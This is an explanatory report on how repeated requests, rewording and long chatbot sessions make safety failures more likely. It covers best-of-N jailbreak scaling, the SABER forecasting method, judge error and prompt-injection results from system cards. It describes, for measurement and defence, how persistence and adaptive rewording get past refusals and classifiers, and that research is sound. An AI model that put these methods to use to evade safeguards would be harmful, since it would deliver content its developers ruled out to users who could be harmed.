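# Repeated and Extended Chatbot Conversations as a Source of Safety Incidents

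## How repeated and extended chats create risk

A chatbot is a program that answers messages in ordinary language. Most current chatbots, including ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, run on a large language model, a neural network that has learned from a very large body of text to predict how a text continues. Developers rule out certain replies, such as working instructions for a weapon or encouragement of self-harm, and train the model to decline requests for them. A safety incident occurs when a user receives such a reply anyway. Safety tests commonly send a model many harmful requests, once each, and count the bad replies. In real use, chatbots have a great many users, and people repeat requests, reword them, and carry on one conversation for hours.

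### Sampling and refusal

A language model writes its reply in tokens, which are words or fragments of words. At each step it gives every possible next token a probability, and the software samples one, meaning it draws a token at random according to those probabilities. The software adds that token to the text, and the model computes new probabilities for the next one. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT and our foundation models are developed* gives the example of a sentence about someone who, instead of turning left, turned somewhere else. "Right", "around" and "back" all fit, so asking the same question again can produce a different answer.

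A setting called temperature controls how strongly the random choice of each token favours the most likely ones. At zero, the software always picks the most likely token, which in theory makes replies repeatable, but in practice they still vary. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a technical article from the AI company Thinking Machines, traces most of the remaining variation to server load. A server handles many users' requests in batches, and the size of the batch changes the order in which the hardware adds up numbers. This slightly changes the rounding, which can change which token is picked when two are almost equally likely.

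A refusal is a reply in which the model declines a request its developer has ruled out. The model generates it as it does any other reply, by sampling one token at a time. Safety training makes the tokens that open a refusal very likely after a harmful request, but other openings remain possible. If the model samples a token that begins an answer, the next tokens continue from there, and the user may receive something the model would have declined to provide on most other occasions.

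*The Instability of Safety* (Larsen, 2025) measured how often models respond differently to the same harmful request when it is repeated. Larsen gave four small open models 876 harmful requests, 20 times each, using four temperatures and five random seeds. A second language model labeled each reply as a refusal, partial help with caveats, or full compliance. Depending on the model, 18% to 28% of the requests received more than one label across the 20 runs. At temperature zero, 5% to 12% still did, though some of those changes came from inconsistent labeling rather than different replies. The figures also count changes between refusal and partial help, so the share of requests that went from refusal to full compliance is smaller.

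Repeating a request more times turns up rarer failures. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) sent 313 undisguised harmful requests to five open models. When Llama-3.1-8B gave one reply per request, always choosing the most likely token, it answered 1.6% of the requests harmfully. When it gave 10,000 randomly sampled replies per request, 74% of the requests got at least one harmful reply. For Olmo-3-7B, the most resistant of the five, the share rose from 0.3% to 17.9%. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, by Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), reports a smaller test with 50 requests, 100 replies each, and an older model at its software's default temperature. Half the requests got at least one harmful reply according to the strictest of three automated judges, and 42% did according to an informal reading by hand. They suggest,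 as a hypothesis, that safety training gives "probabilistic suppression rather than robust behavioral exclusion". All of these are small models run without the extra filters of a commercial product, so the sampling mechanism carries over to ChatGPT and Claude but the percentages do not.

*Refusal-Gated Decoding* (2026) proposes changing how the model samples its output to preserve refusals while keeping the variety that high temperatures bring.

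### Turns, sessions and the context window

A turn is one user message and the chatbot's reply. A session is one continuous conversation. The model can read earlier turns in the session through its context window, which Anthropic's developer guide *Context windows* defines as all the text a model can refer to while generating a response, including the response itself.

The model's parameters do not change during a chat. On every turn, the application sends the model the whole conversation so far, ending with the latest message, and the model's reply becomes part of the input for the next turn. The probabilities behind the fiftieth reply therefore depend on the forty-nine earlier exchanges as well as the latest question. If the user sent the same question as the first message of a new session, the probabilities of the possible replies would be different.

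The biggest Claude models have context windows of up to a million tokens, or about three copies of *Moby-Dick* according to Anthropic's user tutorial *How context affects Claude's performance and cost*. The developer guide warns that accuracy and recall degrade as the window fills. That warning is about performance in general, and separate measurements are needed to tell whether refusals weaken over a long conversation.

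When a conversation nears its context limit, the application can have the model write a summary to replace the earlier turns. That summary may omit details, possibly including an early sign that a user is in trouble. Some products also save notes from one session and insert them at the start of the next, so starting a new chat does not always clear the earlier context.

### Four ways exposure grows

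A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to give a reply its safeguards should have prevented. In a draft scale for grading jailbreak severity, Anthropic describes jailbreaks as unusual ways of prompting a model. Risk can also grow when the prompt is ordinary, most simply when a user sends the same message again in a new session and gets a newly generated reply. The chance of failure on each try stays the same, but more tries make at least one failure more likely.

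Rephrasing after a refusal changes the chance itself. Angell and colleagues had another model produce 25 ordinary rewordings of each of 309 harmful requests, with no instruction to get around safeguards, and estimated the probability of a harmful reply to each version. The estimates for a single request could differ by several orders of magnitude. In one case, with the model Phi-4, they ran from under one in a million for the original to 19% for the worst rewording. Someone who reads each refusal and adjusts the next message is searching that range on purpose. Franco (2026), in *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models*, found the same contrast in much stronger systems: automated searches that rewrote requests in response to refusals succeeded on 5% to 9% of 7,826 harmful requests, depending on which of three Anthropic models was the target, while fixed disguises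 succeeded in at most 0.2% of nearly 50,000 tries against each of two of them. (Each of those searches involved several tries, so the two rates do not have quite the same denominator.)

A third route is to extend one conversation. Each turn stays in the context window and affects the next reply, so a user can approach a forbidden subject gradually or drift into it unintentionally. Repeated attempts within the conversation are therefore not independent, and the odds of an unsafe reply change from one attempt to the next.

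Users can also spread requests over several sessions or accounts. A safeguard that checks only the current conversation misses what the same person asked yesterday or is asking at the same time from another account. This lets users make many attempts in parallel or split a task into pieces that each look harmless.

None of this requires an attacker. Angell and colleagues point out that language models answer billions of queries a day, so even very rare failures happen regularly. If one reply in a million went wrong, a billion replies would contain about a thousand bad ones. The true rate is presumably far lower for everyday messages about recipes or spreadsheets than for harmful requests. Long use increases exposure in the same way. A lonely or distressed person who talks to a chatbot every evening for months will have many exchanges on subjects where a bad reply would matter.

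### The chance of at least one failure

Let p be the probability that one reply to a given request is harmful, and n the number of attempts. A single attempt ends safely with probability 1 − p. If the attempts are independent, the probability that all n end safely is that number multiplied by itself n times, or (1 − p)^n. In every other case at least one attempt has failed, so

P(at least one failure in n attempts) = 1 − (1 − p)^n

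With p at 1%, the chance of at least one success is 1 − 0.99^10, or 9.6%, in ten attempts and 63% in a hundred. It reaches 95% at about 298 attempts, the solution to 0.99^n = 0.05 (n = ln 0.05 / ln 0.99). With p at 0.1%, it takes 1,000 attempts to reach 63%. The chance is about 63% in both cases because, when p is small and n equals 1/p, the chance of no success, (1 − p)^n, is close to 1/e, or 37%.

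| Failure rate per reply | 10 attempts | 100 attempts | 1,000 attempts | 10,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9.6% | 63% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| 0.1% | 1.0% | 9.5% | 63% | over 99.9% |
| 0.01% | 0.1% | 1.0% | 9.5% | 63% |

The table's diagonal shows that a model that fails a tenth as often can withstand about ten times as many attempts before reaching the same risk. Each row shows that further attempts add less risk once failure has become likely. *An Empirical Study of Multi-Generation Sampling for Jailbreak Detection* (2026) reports the same flattening in measured data, with most of the rise between small and moderate numbers of samples.

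The chance of at least one failure, 1 − (1 − p)^n, is close to the average number of failures, n × p, only when n × p is well below one. Angell and colleagues mistakenly equate the two in a footnote. For a million queries a day, each with a one-in-a-million chance of harm, they correctly calculate an average of one harmful output a day, but the chance of at least one is 63%. About 37% of days would pass without a harmful output, and some others would bring two or more.

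A value of p near 1% is plausible. Anthropic's *Claude 4.1 System Card*, from August 2025, reports harmless replies to 98.76% of single requests that clearly broke its usage policy, so the remaining 1.24% of replies were harmful. This figure is an average over many requests, and some draw harmful replies far more often than others, so it does not give p for any particular request. Testing a request once does not give p either, because, as *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) notes, one try at one prompt can only show a failure rate of 0% or 100%.

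Attempts are independent if the result of one does not affect the next, and the formula also requires p to stay constant. Sending the same message in a series of new sessions comes fairly close to meeting both conditions. Nguyen and colleagues, who use the same formula, caution that it may not describe adaptive attempts. Suppose a user learns from each refusal, so that the chance of success rises from 1% on the first try to 5% on the second and 20% on the third. The chance of at least one success is then 1 − 0.99 × 0.95 × 0.80, or about 25%, compared with about 3% for three independent tries at 1% each.

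Filters can reduce the risk from repetition. Many products add a safety classifier, a separate model that can block inputs or outputs. If it always blocks a particular input, sending that input a hundred times is no more effective than sending it once, and the formula badly overstates the risk. A classifier that screens outputs offers less protection against repetition, since each attempt produces a new reply that it might miss. If a model fails 1% of the time and an output classifier misses 5% of those failures at random, one reply in 2,000 is a failure that gets through. Over 1,000 attempts, the chance of at least one such failure is 39%.

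This report therefore distinguishes the failure rate per reply from the number of replies. A "5% success rate" can mean that 5% of replies were harmful, or that 5% of requests eventually succeeded after hundreds of tries, and those describe very different systems. Training and classifiers affect the rate, while message limits and account suspensions affect the number of replies. The rate also depends on the product and its settings, not only on the model. For example, Anthropic found that Claude Opus 5 handled harmful requests better on the company's own website, where safety instructions precede the conversation, than through the programming interface without those instructions.

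### Why incidents recur after a fix

When a developer learns of a jailbreak, it can retrain the model or adjust a classifier until the reported inputs stop working. This removes known failures, but the public can still use the chatbot, and unreported inputs still have some probability of causing a failure. Suppose a patch cuts the failure rate from 1% to 0.1% per attempt. The chance of at least one failure in a thousand attempts is then about 63%, the same as it was for a hundred attempts before the patch, so a tenfold increase in use would cancel the benefit.

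Driving the remaining rate to zero would mean blocking more legitimate work. Anthropic's account of the cybersecurity safeguards on Claude Fable 5 describes a "safety margin", a band of mostly harmless requests that the classifiers block because they resemble dangerous ones. Widening the band catches more misuse but also blocks more harmless requests. The company set it wider for Fable 5 than for earlier models, yet it appears to expect more reports of jailbreaks. It still runs a programme through which outside researchers can submit new ones, and its draft severity scale allows a higher grade for a jailbreak that exploits some fundamental capability and will take a long time to patch.

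The rate can also rise when a new version replaces an old one. Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos 5.1 gave undesirable replies to single harmful requests somewhat more often than other recent Claude models did. In Franco's tests, the two kinds of attack that all three models faced succeeded 2.7% of the time against Fable 5 and 8.2% of the time against its successor, Fable 5.1. Franco used a newer attacking model for the second round, which may account for part of the gap. Even so, safeguards that worked on one version need to be tested again on the next.

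## Success rates when the same request is tried many times

Researchers summarise safety test results as an attack success rate (ASR), the share of harmful requests that lead to a harmful reply. ASR@N is the share of requests for which at least one of N attempts succeeds, so a test that tries each request once measures ASR@1.

*Best-of-N Jailbreaking* (Hughes, Price and colleagues, 2024) reports success rates of 89% on GPT-4o and 78% on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, two of the leading models of the time, with up to 10,000 varied attempts per request. The success rate roughly followed a power law, in which each tenfold increase in attempts shrank the gap between the success rate and 100% by about the same factor.

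### Why the average follows a power law

The formula for independent attempts predicts much faster growth. Under that formula, the chance that all N attempts on one request fail, (1 − p)^N, declines exponentially, shrinking by a constant factor with each additional attempt. Under a power law, it takes a tenfold increase in attempts to shrink the chance of failure by a constant factor. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) reanalyzed the jailbreaking data, which covered 159 requests, in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* They found that the failure rate on each individual request fell exponentially with the number of attempts, while the average across all requests fell as a power law for most of the models.

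The rise in the average success rate slows down because the requests differ in how likely each attempt is to succeed. For example, four requests with success probabilities of 10%, 1%, 0.1% and 0.01% per attempt have an average of 2.8%. The table compares them with four requests that all have a probability of 2.8%.

| Share of requests with at least one success | 1 attempt | 10 attempts | 100 attempts | 1,000 attempts | 10,000 attempts |
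|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four unequal requests | 2.8% | 19% | 43% | 68% | 91% |
| Four equal requests | 2.8% | 25% | 94% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |

After 100 attempts, the easiest of the unequal requests has almost certainly succeeded, and the next has a 63% chance of having succeeded. The other two are still unlikely to have succeeded. Trying the easiest request another 900 times adds almost nothing to the average success rate, so further growth has to come from requests that need hundreds or thousands of attempts.

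Schaeffer and colleagues worked out how common hard requests must be for the average to follow a power law. After N attempts, the requests that have not yet succeeded are mostly those whose chance of success per attempt, p, is below about 1/N. Suppose that, for small x, the share of requests with p below x is proportional to x^b, where b is positive. Then the share that still has not succeeded after N attempts is roughly proportional to N^(−b), a power law with exponent b. Schaeffer and colleagues proved this for large N. They also proved that, under mild conditions, the average can follow a power law only if the probabilities are distributed this way near zero. A smaller b means that very hard requests are more common and the average climbs more slowly.

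The exception in the data was Llama 3 8B, a small open model on which success rose faster than any power law. Schaeffer and colleagues attribute this to the test set having no cluster of extremely hard requests, since every request succeeded within the sampling budget. Something similar must eventually happen in any finite test set in which every request can succeed, because the curve turns exponential once the hardest request accounts for nearly all the remaining failures. *Escaping Alignment* (2026) finds that success does not follow one fixed power law, and that the exponential turn in earlier results is consistent with this effect of finite test sets.

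Small tests give the least information about the hard requests that determine the long-run success curve. Requests with success rates of 0.1% and 0.001% per attempt will each usually show no successes in 100 attempts, although the first is a hundred times more likely to succeed on each try. Schaeffer and colleagues therefore fitted one distribution to all the requests together, accounting for the number with no observed success. In simulations where they knew the true exponent, this method's relative error was about a tenth of that from fitting a straight line to the success curve on logarithmic axes.

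### Predicting a thousand attempts from a hundred

*Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (Feng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) turns the same idea into a forecasting method called SABER. It assumes that the success probabilities of the test requests follow a Beta distribution, a family of curves between 0 and 1 with two parameters, α and β. A smaller α means more very hard requests, with success probabilities close to 0, and when α is below 1 the curve rises steeply towards 0. Similarly, β controls how many requests have success probabilities close to 1.

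Averaging (1 − p)^N over a Beta distribution gives an exact expression for the share of requests that remain unbroken:

1 − ASR@N = [Γ(α + β) / Γ(β)] × [Γ(β + N) / Γ(α + β + N)]

Here Γ is the gamma function, which extends factorials beyond whole numbers. The first bracket does not depend on N. For large N, the second bracket is approximately N^(−α), so 1 − ASR@N follows the same power law as before, in proportion to N^(−α).

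The formula also holds for a smaller number of attempts n, which a tester can afford to measure directly. Dividing the expression for N by the one for n removes the unknown constant and leaves the estimator that Feng and colleagues recommend for most uses:

ASR@N ≈ 1 − (1 − ASR@n) × (n/N)^α

The tester measures ASR@n and estimates α from the number of successes on each request, choosing the values of α and β that make all the counts together most probable. In this calculation, zero successes in 100 attempts is evidence that a request's probability of success is low, but not necessarily zero.

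Suppose 60% of requests have succeeded within 100 attempts and α is 0.4. For a forecast at 1,000 attempts, n/N is 0.1, and 0.1^0.4 is about 0.40. The share of requests that have not succeeded falls from 40% to 0.40 × 40%, or 16%, so ASR@1000 is about 84%. If all the requests were equally vulnerable, that share would be 0.4^10, about 0.01%, and ASR@1000 would be 99.99%. Reaching a 95% success rate would take 327 attempts if the requests were equally vulnerable, compared with about 18,000 if α is 0.4.

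Under Feng and colleagues' formula, a larger α means risk grows faster with more attempts. Starting from the same 60% success rate at 100 attempts, an α of 0.2 gives 75% at 1,000 attempts, and an α of 0.8 gives 94%. At one point they write the opposite, that a small α means risk grows quickly.

Their measurements agree with the formula. They tested 159 requests from HarmBench, a public collection of harmful test requests, using three automated attack methods, two target models (GPT-4.1-mini and Llama-3.1-8B) and two automated judges. For each of the twelve combinations, they made 10,000 attempts per request, which gave them a reliable ASR@1000 to check forecasts against. The table shows the three attacks on GPT-4.1-mini, as scored by HarmBench's own classifier. The forecasts use 100 attempts per request.

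| Attack method | Fitted α | Measured ASR@1000 | SABER forecast | Baseline forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts from a specially trained model | 0.16 | 75.2% | 74.3% | 63.4% |
| Random variation | 0.37 | 92.6% | 89.4% | 77.2% |
| Strategic rewriting | 0.99 | over 99.9% | 99.7% | 97.5% |

The first two rows also show that ranking attacks by a single attempt can mislead. In the fitted distributions, the first-attempt success rate is about 27% for the specially trained model and 15% for random variation. Random variation had overtaken the trained model by the fifteenth attempt and led by 17 percentage points at 1,000 attempts. A developer who tested each request once would have concentrated on the attack that is less successful when a user keeps trying.

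Across all twelve combinations, SABER's forecasts of ASR@1000 missed by 1.66 percentage points on average, compared with 12.04 for the baseline. The baseline treats each request's observed success rate as its true probability and applies the independence formula to it. It therefore predicts that a request with no successes in 100 attempts will never succeed. But if the request's true probability were 0.2%, it would have an 82% chance of no successes in 100 attempts and an 86% chance of at least one in 1,000. The baseline therefore underestimates ASR@1000, while applying the formula to one average probability for the whole test set overestimates it, as in the four-request example.

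SABER's average error is low partly because some cases were easy to forecast. One attack had already reached a success rate of 99% to 100% on Llama-3.1-8B, which left little to predict. The largest miss was for random variation on GPT-4.1-mini under the second judge, where SABER predicted 82.5% and the measured rate was 88.6%. Nine of the twelve forecasts were too low, which is worse in a safety test than being too high. Feng and colleagues acknowledge this tendency to underestimate.

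The method can also estimate how many attempts an attacker needs to reach a given ASR. In three cases, Feng and colleagues used 200 attempts per request to predict when ASR would reach 95%. The predictions were 466, 382 and 197 attempts, and the measured values were 484, 320 and 223. An attempt count may be easier to use than a percentage because a developer can compare it with message limits or with the point at which an account gets flagged.

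The method needs little data, which may be the more useful result for someone planning a test. Cutting the test set from 159 requests to 80 raised the average error only from 1.7 to 2.1 points, and cutting it to 40 raised it to 2.9. In a simulation with 10,000 attempts in total, the estimate of α was steadiest with about ten attempts on each of 1,000 requests. Using the same number of attempts on only a few requests works poorly, because the forecast depends on how vulnerability varies between requests.

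A company studying its own traffic could not ensure that every request was tried the same number of times. Feng and colleagues simulated this by randomly varying the number of attempts between 1 and 100, and used a version of SABER that does not need a measured ASR@n. Its forecasts of ASR@200 on GPT-4.1-mini were off by an average of 2.5 points, compared with 13.8 for the baseline. These forecasts apply to repeated attempts at a known set of requests, and predicting the worst outcome among millions of different queries is a separate problem.

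### Where the forecast can go wrong

SABER depends on the Beta distribution describing the requests reasonably well. Nine of the twelve combinations passed Feng and colleagues' statistical test of fit. The other three had borderline results or too many requests that succeeded almost always or almost never. *Depth, Not Breadth* (2026) reports the same problem with a different attack. One group of requests succeeded on nearly every attempt and a long tail succeeded rarely, which a single Beta distribution cannot represent.

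A Beta distribution also gives every request some chance of success, so the forecast approaches 100% as attempts increase. A filter that reliably blocks certain requests would break that assumption. Feng and colleagues describe an extension in which a fraction π of requests can never succeed, so ASR levels off at 1 − π. If 20% of requests were impossible in the worked example, success could never exceed 80%, and the forecast of 84% at 1,000 attempts would be too high. With 100 attempts, testers can hardly tell an impossible request from one that succeeds once in a million tries. This difference has little effect at 1,000 attempts but a large effect over the lifetime of a popular product.

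Halder, Banerjee and Pehlevan (2026) found in *Jailbreak Scaling Laws for Large Language Models* that some adversarial inputs change the growth in success rate over repeated attempts from a power law to an exponential, mainly on weaker models.

A fitted α describes one combination of attack method, model, judge and set of requests, and changing any of these can change α. Both target models were far behind the leading systems of late 2026, and Feng and colleagues did not test the most expensive models available at the time of their study. The formula should apply to stronger models if its assumptions hold for them, but the fitted values should not. The formula also assumes that an attacker learns nothing from refusals.

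*An Empirical Study of Multi-Generation Sampling for Jailbreak Detection* recommends around three samples per request as enough to reveal most of the vulnerability that a test can observe. Its experiments compared one to five samples, on small models. Three samples are better than one, but the success rate of the attacks on GPT-4.1-mini kept rising for hundreds of attempts, so a curve that looks nearly flat between three and five attempts can still rise much further.

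ASR@N also counts a request as a success even if only one try worked by luck. When Hughes and colleagues sent previously successful text prompts another 100 times each, the prompts drew harmful replies on only about 30% of tries. One success is enough if a single answer can cause the harm, but it is less useful to someone who needs reliable help with many questions. ASR@N does not distinguish between these two cases.

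### How judging errors accumulate

All these rates depend on the judge, the person or program that decides whether a reply counts as harmful. In Nguyen and colleagues' test of Llama 2-7B, half the unaltered requests succeeded within 100 replies under the strictest of three judges, compared with 80% under a trained classifier and 100% under keyword matching. With one reply per request, the rate was 0% under all three judges.

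Keyword matching searches for standard refusal phrases and counts any reply without them as a success. When each request was tried 100 times, Llama 2 gave at least one reply without a refusal phrase to every request. Some of the replies that Nguyen and colleagues inspected were incoherent text containing words from the request. The strictest judge was a larger language model that scored replies on whether they refused, how specific they were and how convincing they were. Its result was close to what the researchers found by reading replies informally, though they had not validated the judge for this use. The rise in the success rate from zero is probably real, but its size depends heavily on what counts as success.

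Even a good judge can badly inflate ASR@N. If a model never gives a harmful reply but the judge wrongly flags 1% of its replies, the reported success rate would be 1% with one attempt per request. With 100 attempts, it would be 63%, which is the chance of at least one false alarm on a given request. Nguyen and colleagues make the same calculation for 50 attempts and get 39.5%.

If each request is tried 100 times, the judge can wrongly flag at most about one in 2,000 harmless replies to keep false alarms below 5% of requests. With 10,000 attempts per request, the limit is about one in 195,000. Checking the judge's accuracy on a few hundred replies cannot establish error rates that low.

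These figures assume that the judge's mistakes are independent and equally likely on every request. Real mistakes probably cluster. For example, a judge might repeatedly misclassify replies about chemistry but make no errors on requests for threatening letters. For a given average error rate, clustering reduces the number of requests with a false alarm, so 63% is the upper limit for a 1% error rate over 100 independent attempts.

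Harmful replies that the judge misses matter less as the number of attempts grows. Suppose a model gives harmful replies 5% of the time and the judge misses a fifth of them. The measured rate on one attempt is 4% instead of 5%. After 100 attempts, it is 98% instead of 99%, because the judge has to catch only one of the several harmful replies a request has produced. A slightly too lenient judge may therefore suit a test with many attempts better than one that flags too many harmless replies. In a test with a single attempt, the two kinds of error should be weighted more equally.

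The same issue affects SABER, because its forecasts depend on which judge scores the responses. For random variation on Llama-3.1-8B, the measured ASR@1000 was 97.6% with HarmBench's classifier and 88.0% with a general-purpose language model as judge, and the fitted values of α were 0.81 and 0.54, respectively. A judge with a constant rate of false alarms would also give every request a measurable chance of "success", including the impossible ones. The cluster of very hard requests would disappear from the data, and the curve would eventually turn exponential because of the false alarms, regardless of the model's safety.

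Checking by hand can be practical because a reviewer doesn't always have to read all of the hundred or so replies to a request. If several are flagged, confirming that one is harmful is enough to settle the result. Requests with only one or two flagged replies need the most care because false alarms are most likely to decide their results. Nguyen and colleagues also recommend testing the judge on the complete procedure, including any step that picks the worst of many replies, because a judge that is accurate on individual replies may not be accurate after such a selection.

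They also recommend comparing an attack that gets 100 attempts with the original request sent 100 times under the same settings. Otherwise, a researcher may credit clever wording with successes that repetition alone would have produced. They suggest publishing the success rate at several numbers of attempts, so that readers can see whether a low rate reflects a resistant model or too few attempts.

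### Attempt counts in system cards

Developers report safety tests of new models in documents called system cards. When system cards give success rates by number of attempts, the figures mostly concern prompt injection. In this kind of attack, a third party rather than the chatbot's user hides instructions in material the model will read, such as a web page or an email. More attempts still make at least one success more likely, but the percentages do not measure how often a user could get a forbidden answer by asking again.

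The clearest data on repeated attempts come from tests of Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic released in November 2025. According to The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*, strong attacks on a benchmark from the security company Gray Swan succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63% with a hundred. If every target had been equally vulnerable, a 4.7% chance per attempt would have led to success rates of 38% after ten attempts and 99% after a hundred. The measured rates were lower, as Schaeffer and colleagues' explanation predicts, because early attempts succeeded against the easy targets and left the harder ones.

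Fitting a power law to the last two points gives an exponent of about 0.25 and a forecast of 79% at 1,000 attempts. The forecast is rough because it relies on only two measurements and assumes the attempts were independent.

Anthropic's February 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.6 separated attack results by setting and by whether extra safeguards were on. VentureBeat reports that when the model operated a computer through its graphical interface, one attempt at an attack succeeded 17.8% of the time without the safeguards. By the 200th attempt, the rate had reached 78.6% without them and 57.1% with them. In a restricted coding environment, no attack succeeded within 200 attempts. A single success rate for the model would have hidden this difference between settings.

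According to a summary on the Japanese technology site TechFeed, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, dated 24 July, reports results on a newer test of indirect prompt injection. The older benchmark was no longer informative because Claude models had come close to the best possible score. Anthropic developed the newer test with Gray Swan and the British and American government AI institutes. It uses 1,130 attacks in 28 scenarios covering coding, tool use and the operation of graphical interfaces.

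| Model | Test | One attempt | More attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Gray Swan benchmark | 4.7% | 33.6% after 10, 63% after 100 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Graphical interface, no safeguards | 17.8% | 78.6% after 200 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Newer benchmark | 0.5% | 5.5% after 15 |
| Claude Opus 5 | Newer benchmark | 0.2% | 2.0% after 15 |

Only the last two rows are directly comparable. The success rate after 15 attempts fell by more than half between those two versions, which is a real improvement. Repetition still matters at very low rates, since for both models an attack was at least ten times as likely to succeed within 15 attempts as in one. The drop from 63% to 2.0% across the whole table is much weaker evidence of improvement, because the attacks, the scenarios and the number of attempts all changed. In September 2026, Anthropic described Claude Mythos 5.1 as its most robust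 model to date on the newer benchmark.

Other developers have published less of this kind of information. VentureBeat compared safety documents from the first half of 2026 and found that Anthropic showed how attack success rates rose with repeated attempts, while OpenAI gave a single score for GPT-5.5 and Google published no prompt-injection results for its Gemini 3 models. In October, OpenAI again gave only single scores for GPT-6 Sol. *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (Cross, 2026) reports them as 99.99% robustness against direct attacks and 97.13% against instructions hidden in outside content.

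If the second score means that 2.87% of single attempts succeeded, the success rate after 100 attempts could be anywhere from 2.87% to about 95%. It would be 2.87% if attempts always succeeded on the same test cases and never on the rest, and about 95% if every attempt had a 2.87% chance of succeeding on every case. Claude Opus 4.5's rate was 63%, well inside the corresponding range of 4.7% to 99%. Measuring the rate for GPT-6 Sol after even ten attempts would rule out much of its range.

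## Forecasting rare failures from a small test

SABER forecasts what happens when people keep trying a known set of requests. A deployed chatbot also receives requests that nobody tested. Suppose one query in 100,000 reliably draws a harmful reply. A test of 1,000 queries has a 99% chance of containing no such query, so the model will probably pass. But ten million queries after release would include about 100 that draw a harmful reply.

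Larger tests only partly close this gap. Sheahan and Carroll (2026) calculate in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* that a test of 100,000 replies has a 95% chance of catching a failure that occurs in 0.003% of replies. A test would need 100 million replies to have the same chance of catching a failure a thousand times rarer.

In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025), Jones, Tong and colleagues, most of whom worked at Anthropic, proposed extrapolating instead. Their method measures how close each test query came to causing a failure, which a pass-or-fail result doesn't show.

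### Three measures of risk

The elicitation probability of a query is the chance that one sampled reply to it shows the unwanted behaviour. Earlier sections called it p.

Jones and colleagues forecast three quantities. The worst-query risk is the highest elicitation probability among n queries. The behaviour frequency is the share of queries whose elicitation probability exceeds a chosen threshold, such as 50%, so it counts only queries that fail routinely. The aggregate risk is the chance of at least one harmful reply when each of the n queries gets one reply:

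1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ)

This is the formula for repeated attempts, with a separate p for each query. The aggregate risk can be high even if no single query is very dangerous.

### Extending the line

The method first converts each elicitation probability p into a score, using natural logarithms:

ψ = −log(−log p)

A higher p gives a higher score. A p of 0.01% scores −2.22, a p of 50% scores 0.37, and the score grows without limit as p approaches 100%. The next step is to rank the test queries and estimate how rare each high score is. In a test of 1,000, the highest score stands for roughly one query in 1,000, the second highest for two in 1,000, and so on. The method then fits a straight line to the ten highest scores:

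log S = aψ + b

Here S is the share of queries that score above ψ. The slope a is negative because higher scores are rarer. To forecast the score that one query in n exceeds, set S to 1/n:

log(1/n) = aψ + b

Since log(1/n) equals −log n, the forecast is

ψ = −(log n + b) / a

and converting back gives p = exp(−exp(−ψ)). Jones and colleagues print log n − b in place of log n + b, which is a sign error. It is presumably only a misprint, because forecasts made that way would have been wildly wrong.

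The straight line means that each tenfold increase in the number of queries multiplies −log p by the same factor. Suppose the worst of 100 queries has an elicitation probability of 0.01%, and the worst of 1,000 has one of 0.1%. Then −log₁₀ p falls from 4 to 3, so the factor is three quarters. The last three rows of the table apply this factor again.

| Number of queries | −log₁₀ p for the worst query | Worst-query risk |
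|---|---|---|
| 100 | 4 | 0.01% |
| 1,000 | 3 | 0.1% |
| 10,000 | 2.25 | 0.56% |
| 100,000 | 1.69 | 2.1% |
| 1,000,000 | 1.27 | 5.4% |

After the first two rows, the forecast rises less than tenfold per row and never exceeds 100%. Continuing the tenfold rise between those rows would give 1%, 10% and 100%, and then impossible values. The misprinted formula would give a forecast of 98% for 10,000 queries instead of 0.56%.

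The same table gives the behaviour frequency. About one query in 100,000 exceeds a threshold of 2.1%. To estimate the aggregate risk, Jones and colleagues simulate a deployment by drawing elicitation probabilities at random. They take the common ones from the test and the rare ones from the line.

The expectation of a straight line comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that engineers use to estimate the size of a hundred-year flood. Under fairly general conditions, the highest value in a large sample follows one of three families of distributions. Jones and colleagues assume that their scores belong to the Gumbel family, for which log S becomes a straight line at high scores. They support this assumption with plots in which the top scores look roughly straight, and with an analogy to how language models improve with more training. The theory does not establish how many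 queries a test needs before the line appears.

Anthropic's *Forecasting rare language model behaviors* compares the method to measuring a lake's temperature at a few shallow depths and predicting the temperature further down. Real lakes often have a layer where the temperature drops abruptly, and shallow measurements would miss it.

### How accurate the forecasts were

Jones and colleagues tested the method on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and their base models, using requests for instructions about 10 dangerous chemicals and 9 biological agents. For each substance, a language model wrote 100,000 queries meant to draw out the information. They repeatedly split these into small tests of 100 to 1,000 queries and simulated deployments of 10,000 to 90,000, then compared the forecast from each test with the actual worst query in the deployment.

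Sampling enough replies to measure very small probabilities would have taken too much computation. In most of the experiments, the researchers therefore counted only one fixed sentence per substance as a harmful reply. Multiplying the model's probabilities for the tokens in that sentence gives its exact probability, however small. For behaviour frequency, they used the probability of a single key word in the sentence, because the probability of the whole sentence rarely crossed a threshold.

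The baseline was a log-normal forecast, which fits a bell curve to all the scores and so extrapolates mainly from typical queries. The table shows average errors in orders of magnitude, so an error of 1 means a forecast was off by a factor of ten.

| Forecast | Line through the top ten | Log-normal baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Worst-query risk | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Behaviour frequency | 0.8 | 3.7 |
| Aggregate risk, from 1,000 test queries | 1.3 | 2.5 |

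The forecasts of worst-query risk were within a factor of ten of the truth 72% of the time, and 86% of the time for tests of 900 queries and deployments of 90,000. Underestimating the risk is more dangerous than overestimating it. The line underestimated it in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for the baseline.

If 72% of forecasts were off by less than one order of magnitude and the overall average was 1.7 orders, the other 28% must have been off by more than three orders of magnitude on average, or a factor of over 2,000. These misses are less alarming because most of the exact sentences being forecast had tiny probabilities, and the average error was under two percentage points. A forecast of one in a billion is also no more reassuring than one in a million if the danger is a different sentence with the same content.

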